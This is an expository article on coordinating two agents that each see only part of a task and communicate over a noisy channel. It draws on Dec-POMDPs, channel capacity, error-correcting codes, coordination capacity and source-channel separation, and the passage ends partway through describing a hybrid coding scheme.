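# Coordinating two agents over a noisy channel when each sees only part of the task

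## The problem: a shared task, private observations and an unreliable link

Coordination over a noisy channel is the problem of getting two or more agents to act well together when each observes only part of the situation and the link between them garbles or drops some of what they send. It belongs partly to information theory, the mathematics of communication, and partly to decentralised control theory, which studies how several agents make decisions when each has different information. Robot teams, drone swarms and convoys of self-driving cars face this problem. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) still lists limited bandwidth and signal noise among the major hurdles for such systems.

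*Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration* (Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues, 2018) describes a small task that contains every part of the problem. Two agents move on a square grid, four cells by four in the simulations, and aim to enter a goal cell in the top right corner at the same time. Each starts in a random cell and knows only its own position. At every time step, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put, and sends the other agent a message of B bits. Each bit flips independently with probability q, and the message arrives one step later. The episode ends as soon as either agent reaches the goal. If they arrive together, both receive a reward of 3; if one arrives alone, both receive 1. Each step that passes multiplies the reward by 0.9.

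With these numbers, an agent that gets near the goal first does better to wait for its partner than to go in alone. Suppose one agent is next to the goal and the other is in the opposite corner, six moves away. Going in alone yields 1, while waiting five more steps for the partner yields 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77. This is the largest possible difference in starting distance, so an agent that knew its partner's position would always wait. But each agent has only its own position and a string of bits from the previous step, any of which may be wrong.

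### From the grid to a general model

The general problem has a task state s, which in the rendezvous is the pair of positions. Each agent i has a private observation oᵢ of the state and chooses an action aᵢ and a message mᵢ. The channel turns the messages into outputs y₁ and y₂, and agent i receives yᵢ. Both agents get the same reward R(s, a₁, a₂), so neither gains by misleading the other.

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a finite set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and tables giving the probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) of moving to state s′, the probability that the agents then observe o₁ and o₂, and the expected reward. A local policy maps an agent's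 observations so far to its next action. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or, as in the rendezvous, over an open-ended run with discounting. A single planner may work out both policies in advance with full knowledge of the tables, but at run time each agent must act on its own observations alone.

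In the rendezvous, the two agents' private observations together determine the state, a special case that Bernstein and colleagues call a DEC-MDP. Only the unreliable link prevents the agents from pooling these observations and acting as a single, fully informed controller would.

A plain Dec-POMDP has no message channel, although one agent can still signal to the other through its actions if the other can see their effects. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) added an explicit language of messages, with a penalty for sending them, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. The problem becomes easier if messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the agents should then share every observation at every step, which lets them act as one centralised decision-maker. They have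 to choose what to send only when messages carry a penalty, arrive late, hold few bits or can be corrupted.

Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Communications*, handle noise by treating the channel as part of the environment. A message becomes part of the sender's action, and whatever comes out of the channel becomes part of the receiver's observation. For a link with a one-step delay, the enlarged state is (s, y₁, y₂). Agent i picks the pair (aᵢ, mᵢ) and observes the pair (oᵢ, yᵢ), and the probability of the next state is

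T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × P(y₁′, y₂′ | m₁, m₂),

where P describes the channel. The reward stays as it was, so the agents earn nothing for a message that merely arrives intact. The result is again a Dec-POMDP, which means that general theorems and algorithms for Dec-POMDPs apply to it.

The product in that formula assumes that the link works equally well wherever the agents go and whatever they do. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, point out that existing models of costly, delayed, noisy and intermittent communication share this assumption, which they drop in their own model. In their example, aircraft and boats move patients from aid stations to hospitals, and the chance of making contact can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so planning must also account for how those actions affect later communication. Most of the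 theory keeps the simpler product form.

### Measuring what gets through

The measures of information come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. The entropy of a random quantity x, which takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. For equally likely values this is the logarithm of their number, so 16 equally likely cells make 4 bits. Uneven odds lower it. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter rather than 2, and the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 achieve exactly that average length.

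H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains after one has seen y. The mutual information I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y) is the number of bits that y provides about x, which differs from the share of correct symbols. In Shannon's example, a link carries 1,000 equally likely binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its rate is 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and identifying them would take another 81 bits per second. If the link gets half the digits wrong, 500 per second are still correct by chance, but the rate is zero because the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

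The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between its input and its output, over all ways of choosing the input. The rendezvous link is a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with probability q. Here the noise contributes

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of uncertainty per use, whatever the sender does. The output can hold at most one bit, and it does so when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore

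C = 1 − h(q),

which is about 0.71 bits per use at q = 0.05, 0.50 at q = 0.11 and 0.28 at q = 0.2. The fall is steep at the start: flipping one bit in nine already costs half the capacity.

Radio links are often modelled instead as a Gaussian channel, in which the sender transmits a real number and the channel adds normally distributed noise. Shannon derived its capacity for signal power P, noise power N and bandwidth W as W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second, or ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per transmitted number. This gives half a bit per number when signal and noise are equally strong, one bit at P = 3N and two bits at P = 15N. At high power, each additional bit per number requires roughly four times the power. Tung and colleagues also use a bursty variant, in which the noise switches at random between quiet and loud, as happens when a nearby transmitter occasionally interferes.

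With message loss, each symbol either arrives intact or, with probability e, does not arrive, and the receiver knows which symbols are missing. By the same definition of capacity, such a channel carries 1 − e bits per binary symbol. Losing a fifth of the bits leaves 0.80 bits per use, whereas flipping a fifth leaves only 0.28. The whole difference comes from the receiver knowing which bits were damaged. The loss figure assumes that the receiver was expecting a message. If agents send only when they have news, the receiver cannot distinguish a lost message from no message.

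### What codes can do, and Shannon's theorem

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can work out which bits went wrong. The (7,4) Hamming code, which Shannon includes as an example of efficient coding, protects four message bits with three extra bits. The message bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the seven-bit block. The sender sets bit 4 so that positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of ones. It then sets bit 2 to do the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and bit 1 for positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The receiver repeats these checks in the same order, writes 1 for each check that fails and 0 for each that passes, and reads the three digits as a binary number. That number is the position of the wrong bit, or zero if nothing went wrong.

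If we number the grid cells from 0 to 15, row by row from the bottom left, the goal is cell 15 and the cell just below it is cell 11, or 1011 in binary. The code word for 1011 is 0110011. If bit 6 flips, the receiver gets 0110001. The checks give 110, which is 6 in binary, so the receiver flips bit 6 back and recovers the message. If bits 6 and 7 both flip, the checks give 001, so the receiver flips bit 1, which was correct, and reads the message as 1000. It then places the other agent in cell 8, four moves from the goal instead of one.

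The code always corrects a single error in a block, but a binary symmetric channel can cause two or more. The table gives the resulting probability that a four-bit position arrives correctly.

| Flip probability q | Capacity (bits per use) | Four unprotected bits all correct | Four bits correct after Hamming decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 63% | 82% |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 41% | 58% |

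The Hamming code sends 4/7 (about 0.57) message bits per channel use. At q = 0.05 this rate is below capacity, so although the seven-bit code fails about 4% of the time, longer codes with the same rate could make errors arbitrarily rare. At q = 0.11 and q = 0.2 the rate is above capacity, and no code with that rate can be reliable, however long it is.

This is Shannon's channel coding theorem applied to one case. For every rate below capacity, codes exist whose error probability is as small as one likes. This is impossible above capacity, because a source that produces H bits per second, on a channel with a capacity of C, leaves the receiver with at least H − C bits per second of uncertainty. The result for rates below capacity is surprising because the obvious way to gain reliability is to repeat everything more often, which drives the rate towards zero.

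The argument for it uses random codes. Over n channel uses there are about 2^(nH(x)) typical input sequences, and any given output has about 2^(nH(x|y)) plausible causes among them. Now pick 2^(nR) of the typical inputs at random to serve as code words, where R is the rate. The chance that some wrong code word lies among the plausible causes of what the receiver sees is roughly

2^(nR) × 2^(nH(x|y)) / 2^(nH(x)) = 2^(−n(C − R)),

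if the input distribution is the one that achieves capacity. With R below C, this goes to zero as n grows. Since random codes do well on average, at least one good code must exist. The proof does not say how to find a practical one.

The theorem depends on conditions that a pair of agents may not meet. It requires long blocks, so the sender must accumulate data before encoding and the receiver must wait for the whole block before decoding. On the four-by-four grid, no agent is more than six moves from the goal. At seven bits per step, six steps allow only 42 channel uses in each direction, and the positions keep changing in the meantime. The designer must also know the channel's error probabilities, because the choice of code and the rule for picking the most likely message both depend on them.

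The remaining condition is that all messages matter equally. Shannon wanted a system that works for every message the source might select, and set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Error probability therefore gives every mistake the same weight. In the rendezvous, reading cell 11 as cell 14 does no harm because both are one move from the goal, but reading it as cell 8 ruins the timing.

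### Why delivery and joint action are different aims

Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, sorted the problems of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the received meaning leads to the desired conduct. Capacity and error probability measure performance at level A, and a common reward measures it at level C.

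Weaver correctly argued that any limit at level A also applies to levels B and C, because both depend on the signals that get through. This is why capacity matters for coordination. When the channel is the only path from agent 1's observation to agent 2's action, that action cannot reflect more bits about the observation than the channel carries.

But reliable delivery is not sufficient for successful joint action. Two agents with perfect knowledge of both positions will still miss each other if the farther one counts on its partner to wait while the partner heads straight in. It isn't necessary either. To time its arrival, an agent needs its partner's distance to the goal and has no use for the exact cell. The 15 possible starting cells, all equally likely, carry about 3.9 bits, but they lie at only six different distances, which carry about 2.5. A scheme that always conveys the distance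 and regularly garbles the cell would be a poor delivery service and a perfectly good way to coordinate. (The signals that emerged in the experiment by Mostaani and colleagues do group cells in roughly this way.)

Tung and colleagues conclude that channel capacity is not the relevant metric "per se" for such tasks, because in their simulations extra bandwidth and signal strength stopped helping beyond some point. They prefer to compare the score a pair of agents achieves over a noisy link with the score possible over a perfect one.

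### What can run short

Bits are the most obvious scarce resource. A link that can be used B times per step, with a capacity of C bits per use, can convey at most B × C bits per step on average.

Time is a separate constraint, because long codes improve accuracy but add delay, and a message that arrives after the decision is useless. Agents can also use timing in place of messages. If they have synchronised clocks and agree beforehand to enter the goal on the sixth step, they meet from every pair of starting cells without sending anything, and their discounted reward is 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77. Messages can then increase the reward only by helping them meet earlier.

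Shared randomness means random bits that both agents hold before the task begins. These bits carry no information about either agent's position, but they let both agents make the same random choice, say between two equally good meeting points, without communicating. A fixed convention would work just as well unless the choice has to be unpredictable or follow prescribed frequencies.

It is harder to make one agent certain about the other by adding bandwidth. Weaver imagines someone who asks a listener "Do you now understand me?" and hears "Certainly, I do", which proves little, because the listener may not have understood the question. A lossy link creates a similar doubt. Agent 1 proposes a time to enter the goal and cannot tell whether the proposal arrived. Agent 2 can confirm, but then cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. In the rendezvous, a lone arrival still earns 1, but this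 doubt would matter far more if arriving alone brought a heavy penalty.

Even when the channel is good and every probability is known, finding the two agents' policies can take too much computation. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable in the worst case with as few as two agents. Designers therefore often consider only a restricted class of policies. In the rendezvous experiment, an agent's message depends only on its current position, and its move depends only on that position and the last message it received. Mostaani and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is suboptimal.

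## How many bits a joint task needs

Agents can often coordinate using far fewer bits than it would take to send everything one agent observed. Suppose a random draw gives agent 1 one of four tasks, and agent 2 must choose a different one. Agent 2 has three acceptable choices whichever task agent 1 has, and it doesn't need to know which one that is.

Cuff, Permuter and Cover developed a theory of such goals in *Coordination Capacity* (2009). They specify the desired behaviour as a joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of observation and action should occur over many rounds, and ask how many bits the agents must exchange to produce it. In the example, each of the twelve pairs of different tasks should occur in a twelfth of the rounds, and the four pairs of identical tasks should never occur.

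### The two-agent theorem

In each round, agent 1 privately observes x and agent 2 takes an action y. The observations are drawn independently from the same distribution p₀(x), and the target is a conditional distribution p(y|x). The agents work in blocks of n rounds. Agent 1 looks at all n observations and sends a message of nR bits over an error-free link, so R is the rate in bits per round. Agent 2 determines its n actions from the message alone.

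Let P(x, y) be the share of the n rounds in which agent 1 observed x and agent 2 did y. The total variation distance between these frequencies and the target is

½ Σ |P(x, y) − p₀(x) p(y|x)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs. A distance of 0.01 means that changing about 1% of the rounds would give the target frequencies. The agents achieve empirical coordination at rate R if there are codes for ever longer blocks under which this distance goes to zero in probability. In other words, for any threshold above zero, the chance of exceeding it vanishes as n grows.

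Cuff and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if

R ≥ I(X; Y),

the mutual information between observation and action under the target distribution. If the agents exchange nothing, agent 2's action has to be independent of agent 1's observation. Random bits that both agents hold in advance do not lower the required rate, although they do matter under the stricter standard of strong coordination, where the whole sequence of actions must look random.

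### Sharing out tasks for less than one bit

With k equally likely tasks, agent 2's action has an entropy of log₂ k bits on its own and log₂(k − 1) bits once agent 1's task is known. The required rate is the difference, log₂(k/(k − 1)).

| Tasks k | Clashes with no message | Bits per round, long blocks | Bits for an errorless single round | Bits to name agent 1's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.000 | 1 | 1.00 |
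| 3 | 33% | 0.585 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.415 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.193 | 1 | 3.00 |

Under the errorless single-round rule, agent 1 sends a warning only if it has task 1. Agent 2 does task 2 if agent 1 sends the warning, and task 1 otherwise.

Less than one bit per round can be enough. With four tasks, agent 1 can look at its tasks for the next three rounds. At least one of the four tasks is not among them, and agent 1 sends the number of that task. Agent 2 then does that task in all three rounds and never clashes with agent 1. This takes 2 bits for three rounds, or 0.67 bits per round, and longer blocks bring the rate closer to 0.415.

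The general proof, like that of Shannon's coding theorem, gives both agents the same random list of 2^(nR) action sequences. Agent 1 searches the list for a sequence that suits its observations and sends its position. With four tasks, a random action differs from agent 1's task with probability 3/4, so a random sequence avoids a clash in all n rounds with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is 2^(−0.415n). A list much longer than 2^(0.415n) will almost certainly contain a suitable sequence. At half a bit per round, a block of 20 rounds allows a list of 1,024 sequences, and agent 1 finds nothing suitable about 4% of the time. For 100 rounds at the same rate, about 360 sequences on the list will fit on average, so failure is practically impossible. That list has about 10¹⁵ entries, so the proof shows that good codes exist but does not provide a practical way to use them. For other targets, a random sequence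 fits with probability roughly 2^(−nI(X;Y)), which is why the mutual information appears in the theorem.

For the converse, suppose that some code achieves the target. Then

nR ≥ I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) ≥ Σ I(Xₜ; Yₜ) ≥ n I(X̄; Ȳ),

where Xⁿ and Yⁿ are the full sequences, Xₜ and Yₜ belong to round t, and X̄ and Ȳ are the observation and action in a round picked at random. The first inequality holds because agent 2 acts on a message of nR bits and knows nothing else about Xⁿ. The second holds because the observations are independent from round to round. For the third, Cuff and colleagues use the fact that mixing the rounds together cannot increase the average information per round. The distribution of X̄ and Ȳ is just the expected frequency table, which must be close to the target, so R cannot be below I(X; Y).

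The results so far assume an error-free link. *Joint Empirical Coordination of Source and Channel* (Le Treust, 2014) extends them to noisy channels. If the transmitted symbols do not themselves affect the task, I(X; Y) must not exceed the channel's capacity per round. A binary symmetric channel with q = 0.11 has a capacity of 0.50 bits per use, so one use per round is enough to share out four tasks, which takes 0.415 bits. Sharing out three tasks takes 0.585 bits, so the agents need more than one use per round, and six uses for every five rounds are enough. Naming agent 1's task out of four would take four uses per round.

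### From frequencies to reward

Most designers care about the reward and have no particular distribution in mind. But once we know which distributions are achievable, finding the highest reward is a matter of choosing the best one. If the common reward in a round is r(x, y) and the channel carries C bits per round, the agents should

maximise Σ p₀(x) p(y|x) r(x, y) subject to I(X; Y) ≤ C.

Le Treust shows that this gives the best long-run average that any code can achieve, again provided that the transmitted symbols do not affect the reward. The designer can therefore search over one small table of probabilities instead of all possible codes for long blocks. The optimisation is also convex, so a numerical method cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum.

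Consider three tasks and one use per round of the channel with q = 0.11. The reward is 1 if the tasks differ and 0 if they clash. By symmetry, the best p(y|x) has some clash probability ε and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two tasks. The mutual information is then

log₂ 3 − h(ε) − (1 − ε),

and this equals 0.50 at ε ≈ 0.013. So although the channel cannot support perfect task sharing, the agents can succeed in 98.7% of rounds, compared with 66.7% if they exchange nothing. The first fraction of a bit is the most valuable: 0.1 bits per round already halves the clash rate from a third to about a sixth. Getting rid of the last 1.3% costs another 0.085 bits, nearly as much as that first halving.

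Mylonakis, Stavrou and Skoglund (2019), in *Empirical Coordination Subject to a Fidelity Criterion*, derive the same trade-off by fixing the allowed error and finding the rate it requires. They let the frequencies miss the target by an average total variation distance of up to Δ, and prove that the required rate is the smallest I(X; Y) among all distributions within Δ of the target. For three tasks, a tolerance of 0.013 lowers the rate from 0.585 to 0.50.

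The same optimisation is the subject of rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded to work out how far one can compress data if some errors are acceptable. A distortion function d(x, y) gives the cost of producing y when the source value was x, and the rate-distortion function

R(D) = min I(X; Y) over all p(y|x) with average distortion at most D

is the lowest rate that keeps the average cost down to D. If we define d(x, y) as the reward lost by doing y when the observation is x, minimising distortion is the same as maximising reward. Cuff and colleagues make the connection exact by showing that the achievable combinations of rate and distortion are a linear projection of the achievable combinations of rate and distribution.

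Cuff and colleagues show that a code cannot do better by producing different frequencies for different sequences of observations, each with an acceptable distortion. Repeating such a code many times gives a longer code at the same rate. Its frequencies settle at the average, which has the same expected distortion.

### When agent 2 has its own observation

So far, agent 2 has known nothing about the state except what the message conveys. In the rendezvous it also knows its own position, and in most team problems it has a private observation z related to x, which information theorists call side information. Side information reduces the number of bits needed, and surprisingly, the reduction can be as large as if agent 1 also saw z.

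Simeone's *Source Coding With Side Information* gives an example with two 3-bit strings that differ in at most one position. Agent 1 has x = 100, agent 2 has z = 110, and agent 2 has to recover x. If agent 1 could see both strings, it would only have to say where they differ. There are four possibilities (nowhere, or in position 1, 2 or 3), so 2 bits are enough.

Two bits are also enough if agent 1 sees only x. The agents agree in advance to group the eight strings into four pairs: 000 with 111, 001 with 110, 010 with 101, and 011 with 100. Agent 1 sends the number of the pair that contains x, in this case the last. The two strings in a pair differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one place of z. Here z is 110, which differs from 011 in two places and from 100 in one, so agent 2 picks 100.

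Error-correcting codes provide such groupings for longer strings. TU Berlin's *Slepian-Wolf Coding* describes a scheme in which agent 1 sends only the results of a code's parity checks on x. Among the strings with the same results, agent 2 picks the one most likely given z. If x and z are 7-bit strings that differ in at most one place, the three checks of the Hamming code are enough, so agent 1 sends 3 bits instead of 7.

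The Slepian–Wolf theorem shows that, for long blocks, agent 2 can recover x with vanishing error at any rate above H(X|Z), the uncertainty about x that remains after it has seen z. Agent 1 could not use a lower rate even if it also saw z. As with the four pairs, a good code sorts all sequences of agent 1's observations into bins. Agent 1 sends the bin number, and agent 2 uses z to find the right sequence in that bin.

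Wyner and Ziv extended this approach to cases where agent 2 does not need x exactly. Cuff and colleagues use a version of it for coordination, in which the agents combine the list of sequences with the bins. Agent 1 picks a sequence u from the list that gives a suitable partial description of its observations, and sends only the number of its bin. Agent 2 recovers u with the help of z and then chooses its action on the basis of both. The description alone would take I(X; U) bits per round, but z already provides I(U; Z) of them, so the message needs

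I(X; U) − I(U; Z) = I(X; U|Z)

bits per round. To find the highest reward, one now has to optimise both the description and the rule by which agent 2 combines it with its own observation.

### When the right action depends on both observations

Agent 2 may only need the value of some function f(x, z), such as which of the two agents is closer to a target. Orlitsky and Roche found the minimum rate for computing such a function in every round. Their answer, explained in *Conditional graph entropy as an alternating minimization problem* (2022), uses a characteristic graph whose vertices are the possible values of x. An edge joins two values if some z is compatible with both but gives a different f for each. Agent 1 must distinguish values joined by an edge, but it may describe values without an edge between them in the same way. The minimum rate is the smallest I(X; W|Z), where W is a set of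 values that contains x and has no edges between its members.

*Distributed Computing for Functions with Certain Structures* (Kuzuoka and Watanabe, 2016) illustrates the result with a card game. In every round, two players each draw one of three cards, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the higher card wins. Player 2 wants to know who won. Telling player 2 the other card would take 1 bit per round, since two cards remain possible. But player 1 only needs to distinguish card 0 from card 2, in case player 2 holds card 1. Player 1 can therefore send "low" for card 0, "high" for card 2, and either of them at random for card 1. When many rounds are encoded together, this takes (2/3)h(1/4), or about 0.54 bits per round. If player 1 could see both cards, a third of a bit per round would be enough, because player 2 is in doubt only when holding card 1.

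Kuzuoka and Watanabe also consider a player 2 who wants only the total number of wins. Sending the total takes 0.5 bits per round, only slightly less than sending the full list of winners, even though the total for a thousand rounds fits into ten bits.

A task with a one-bit answer can require far more than one bit of communication. Suppose each agent has a string of n bits, every combination of strings is possible, and agent 2 wants to know whether the number of positions in which both have a 1 is odd or even. Agent 1 has to send as much as if agent 2 wanted the entire string. Kuzuoka and Watanabe show this as follows. Agent 1's message does not depend on agent 2's string, so agent 2 can use it to work out the answer both for its own string and for one that differs from its own only in position i. The two answers differ exactly when agent 1 has a 1 in position i. By repeating this for every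 position, agent 2 recovers almost all of agent 1's string, and a little extra information fixes the rest, so the message must be about as long as one that lets agent 2 recover the whole string.

If agent 2 instead wants to know whether the number of positions in which the strings differ is odd or even, one bit for the whole block suffices. Agent 1 sends the parity of its own string, and agent 2 adds the parity of its own. The length of the message depends on how many distinctions in x could change the right action for some z that agent 2 might hold, so a designer can't assume that a simple joint decision needs only a short message.

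### Single rounds and disastrous mistakes

These theorems describe long blocks of similar, independent rounds. In Le Treust's scheme, agent 1 uses the channel during one block to describe the next, so it must know its tasks a full block ahead. That is realistic for a schedule of jobs but not for the rendezvous, where the agents meet only once.

The figures are worse for a single round. With four tasks and one use of the channel at q = 0.11, the best rule has agent 2 do task 1 after receiving a 0 and task 2 after receiving a 1. If agent 1 has either of these tasks, it sends the symbol that tells agent 2 to do the other one, and a flipped bit causes a clash. This happens in 5.5% of cases, whereas long blocks could bring the clash rate arbitrarily close to zero.

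Empirical coordination also allows rare mistakes, since it only requires that the frequencies converge. A code that causes a thousand clashes in a million rounds is within 0.1% of a target without clashes. That is acceptable if a clash wastes a little time, but not if it means two aircraft choose the same runway. A large penalty in r(x, y) discourages clashes more strongly, but does not guarantee that none occur.

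Abroshan, Gohari and Jaggi (2018), in *Zero Error Coordination*, replace the target distribution with a set of acceptable actions for each observation x, and require agent 2 to choose an acceptable action every time. For a single round, the problem is to find the smallest collection of actions that includes an acceptable one for every x. Agent 1 then only has to tell agent 2 which action in the collection to use. In task sharing, any two tasks form such a collection, so agent 1 needs to send only the 1 bit listed in the table.

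For long blocks over an error-free link, the required rate is the logarithm of the smallest possible total weight of all actions, where each weight is zero or more and the acceptable actions for each observation have a total weight of at least 1. This formula goes back to McEliece and Posner. With k tasks, each action gets a weight of 1/(k − 1), so the total is k/(k − 1) and the rate is log₂(k/(k − 1)). This equals the rate for empirical coordination, so in this case the guarantee requires no extra rate in long blocks. The smallest total is easy to compute with a linear program, whereas finding the smallest collection for a single round is NP-complete.

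A guessing argument explains why the weights work. If agent 2 ignored the link and guessed the nR-bit message, it would be right with probability at least 2^(−nR). If the code never fails, agent 2 therefore has at least this chance of acting acceptably throughout the block, whatever agent 1 observed. With four tasks, no guessing strategy can guarantee a chance above (3/4)ⁿ, so R must be at least −log₂(3/4), or about 0.415.

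In other tasks, guaranteeing zero error can take many more bits, because the errorless rate depends on which observations are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose agent 1 gets task 4 in only 1% of rounds, and agent 2 may do any task that agent 1 does not have. Agent 2 can do task 4 by default, and agent 1 has to warn it only in those rounds. If vanishing error is acceptable, this takes at most h(0.01), or 0.08 bits per round. Coordination without any error still takes 0.415 bits per round, about five times as much, because the code must also work for the very unlikely blocks in which agent 1 gets task 4 repeatedly.

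Errorless coordination is much less well understood when agent 2 has its own observation. The 3-bit strings are an easy case. *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel Problems* (2024) uses a version of the characteristic graph in which an edge joins two values of x if the same z could occur with both. Joined values need different messages. Each 3-bit string is joined to every other string except the one with all three bits flipped, so four messages are necessary and sufficient. But Abroshan and colleagues note that the best rate for long blocks is unknown in general, even if agent 2 only has to recover x. *Optimal Zero-Error Coding for Computing under Pairwise Shared Side Information* (2022) gives a formula for one class of function-computing problems, which includes every case where all combinations of observations are possible.

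Errorless coordination also requires a link that never fails. On a binary symmetric channel with any q strictly between 0 and 1, any input string can produce any output string, so agent 2 can never rule out any message. Better codes and longer blocks make a disastrous mismatch less likely, but they cannot make it impossible if no action is safe for every observation.

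## When messages and error protection can be designed separately

Communication systems usually work out which bits the receiver needs, then add redundancy in a separate step to protect those bits from noise. The designer of the first step doesn't have to know the channel's error pattern, and the designer of the second doesn't have to know what the bits are for. They only have to agree on how many bits per round pass between the steps. Two agents could then rely on an ordinary radio standard and focus entirely on deciding what to send and how to act. Shannon's source-channel separation theorem gives conditions under which separating the steps doesn't reduce performance.

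The signal now needs a letter of its own. From here on, S is agent 1's private observation in a round, X is the symbol it sends, Y is the symbol that comes out of the channel, and V is agent 2's action. (The original papers use various letters, which the formulas below translate into these.)

### What the separation theorem assumes

Suppose the agents use the channel once per round and lose d(s, v) when agent 2 does v after agent 1 has observed s. By the theorem, long blocks let them keep their average loss down to D if and only if

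R(D) ≤ C,

where R(D) is the rate-distortion function and C the capacity. In terms of frequencies, this is the condition already met in Le Treust, that I(S; V) must not exceed C.

No scheme can beat this limit, even one that combines the two steps, because agent 2's actions cannot reflect more bits about the observations than the channel carries. Separate design can get arbitrarily close to it. A compression code describes a suitable action sequence using slightly more than R(D) bits per round, and an error-correcting code delivers slightly fewer than C bits per round with vanishing error. In the earlier example of three tasks shared out at q = 0.11, nearly all of the remaining 1.3% of clashes would come from compression rather than noise.

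Other designs can do as well as separate design and be more convenient. Suppose S is a fair coin flip that agent 2 has to name, again with q = 0.11. Agent 1 can send S, and agent 2 can repeat whatever arrives, which is right in 89% of rounds. For a fair bit, R(D) is 1 − h(D), and the capacity is 1 − h(q), so no code can push the error rate below 0.11. Sending the unprotected bit is therefore optimal and involves no delay, whereas separate design needs very long blocks to do equally well.

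How long is long enough? Massicot, Cervia and Le Treust (2026), in *Empirical coordination in the finite blocklength regime*, calculate a rate that is sufficient for n rounds over an error-free link. To leading order, it is

I(S; V) + √(v/n) × Q⁻¹(ε),

where ε is the accepted chance of missing the target frequencies, Q⁻¹(ε) is the matching quantile of the normal distribution (2.33 for 1%), and v measures how much the need for information varies from one observation to another. Their numerical example would fit two agents who share a tool. Agent 1 needs it in a third of rounds, in which agent 2 has to do without, and agent 2 uses it in half of the others. A round in which agent 1 needs the tool takes 0.585 bits and any other round takes 0.085, for an average of 0.252. Some blocks contain more of the expensive rounds than others, so the agents need a margin. With a 1% chance of failure, the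 formula gives about 0.31 bits per round for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. If agents share out equally likely tasks, every round needs the same number of bits, v is zero, and the margin shrinks much faster.

Error protection also needs a margin, and a larger one. By the corresponding approximation for channel codes, 100 uses of a channel with q = 0.11 can deliver only about 30 bits with a 1% chance of failure, although the channel's capacity over those uses is about 50 bits. Agents that exchange a few bits per step, as in the rendezvous, are far from the conditions of the theorem, so Mostaani and colleagues compared joint and separate design by experiment.

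The standard theorem also assumes that observations are independent from round to round, that the channel has no memory, and that the designer knows the statistics of both. Memory alone need not ruin separation. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2026), in *Empirical Coordination over Markov Channel with Independent Source*, study a channel whose output depends on the current input and on the previous output Y′. If the task variables S and V are independent of the channel variables, their condition reduces to I(S; V) ≤ I(X; Y|Y′), which again compares a need for bits with a supply of bits. (All of this concerns average rewards and frequencies. Under strong coordination, separation also depends on shared randomness.)

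With more than one sender, separation can fail even with long blocks and perfect knowledge. In a textbook example, two agents each hold one bit and report to a third party over a shared radio channel, whose output is the sum of the two transmitted bits. The agents' bits are 00, 01 or 11 with equal probability, so describing the pair takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Separate design first compresses the two reports into independent messages, which removes the correlation between them, and independent inputs can convey at most 1.5 bits through this channel. If each agent instead transmits its own bit, the signals stay correlated, and the sum is 0, 1 or 2 and always identifies the pair.

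### When the signal is also an action

The remaining premise is that the reward does not depend on the signal. This is reasonable for a radio message, but agents often inform each other through their actions. In *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, Cuff and Zhao (2011) mention the card game bridge, where a player may open with one club to tell a partner that they have no dominant suit, although that bid can also become the contract.

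Cuff and Schieler (2011), in *Hybrid Codes Needed for Coordination over the Point-to-Point Channel*, ask which long-run frequencies of all four quantities S, X, Y and V two agents can produce. With separate design, they get only distributions of the form

P(s) P(v|s) × P(x) P(y|x), with I(S; V) ≤ I(X; Y).

Under separate design, the observation and agent 2's action are independent of the channel's input and output, because an error-correcting code assigns code words to messages without regard to their content. The symbol that agent 1 sends in round 7 depends on a compressed description of the whole block and has no special relation to what agent 1 observed in that round. If the observation S is a fair bit and the reward requires the channel input X to match it, separate design succeeds in half the rounds, even over a perfect channel.

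A hybrid code avoids this by adding a sequence W that both agents use but agent 1 does not transmit directly.

1. Before the task, both agents receive the same random list of 2^(nr) sequences of length n.
2. Agent 1 looks at its n observations and picks a sequence from the list that has the right joint frequencies with them. It almost certainly finds one if r > I(W; S).
3. In each round, agent 1 computes its symbol from that round's observation and that round's entry in the sequence, by a fixed rule x(s, w).
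4. After the block, agent 2 searches the list for the sequence that fits the channel outputs. It finds the right one if r < I(W; Y).
5. Agent 2 then computes each action from the sequence entry and the channel output of that round, by a fixed rule v(w, y).

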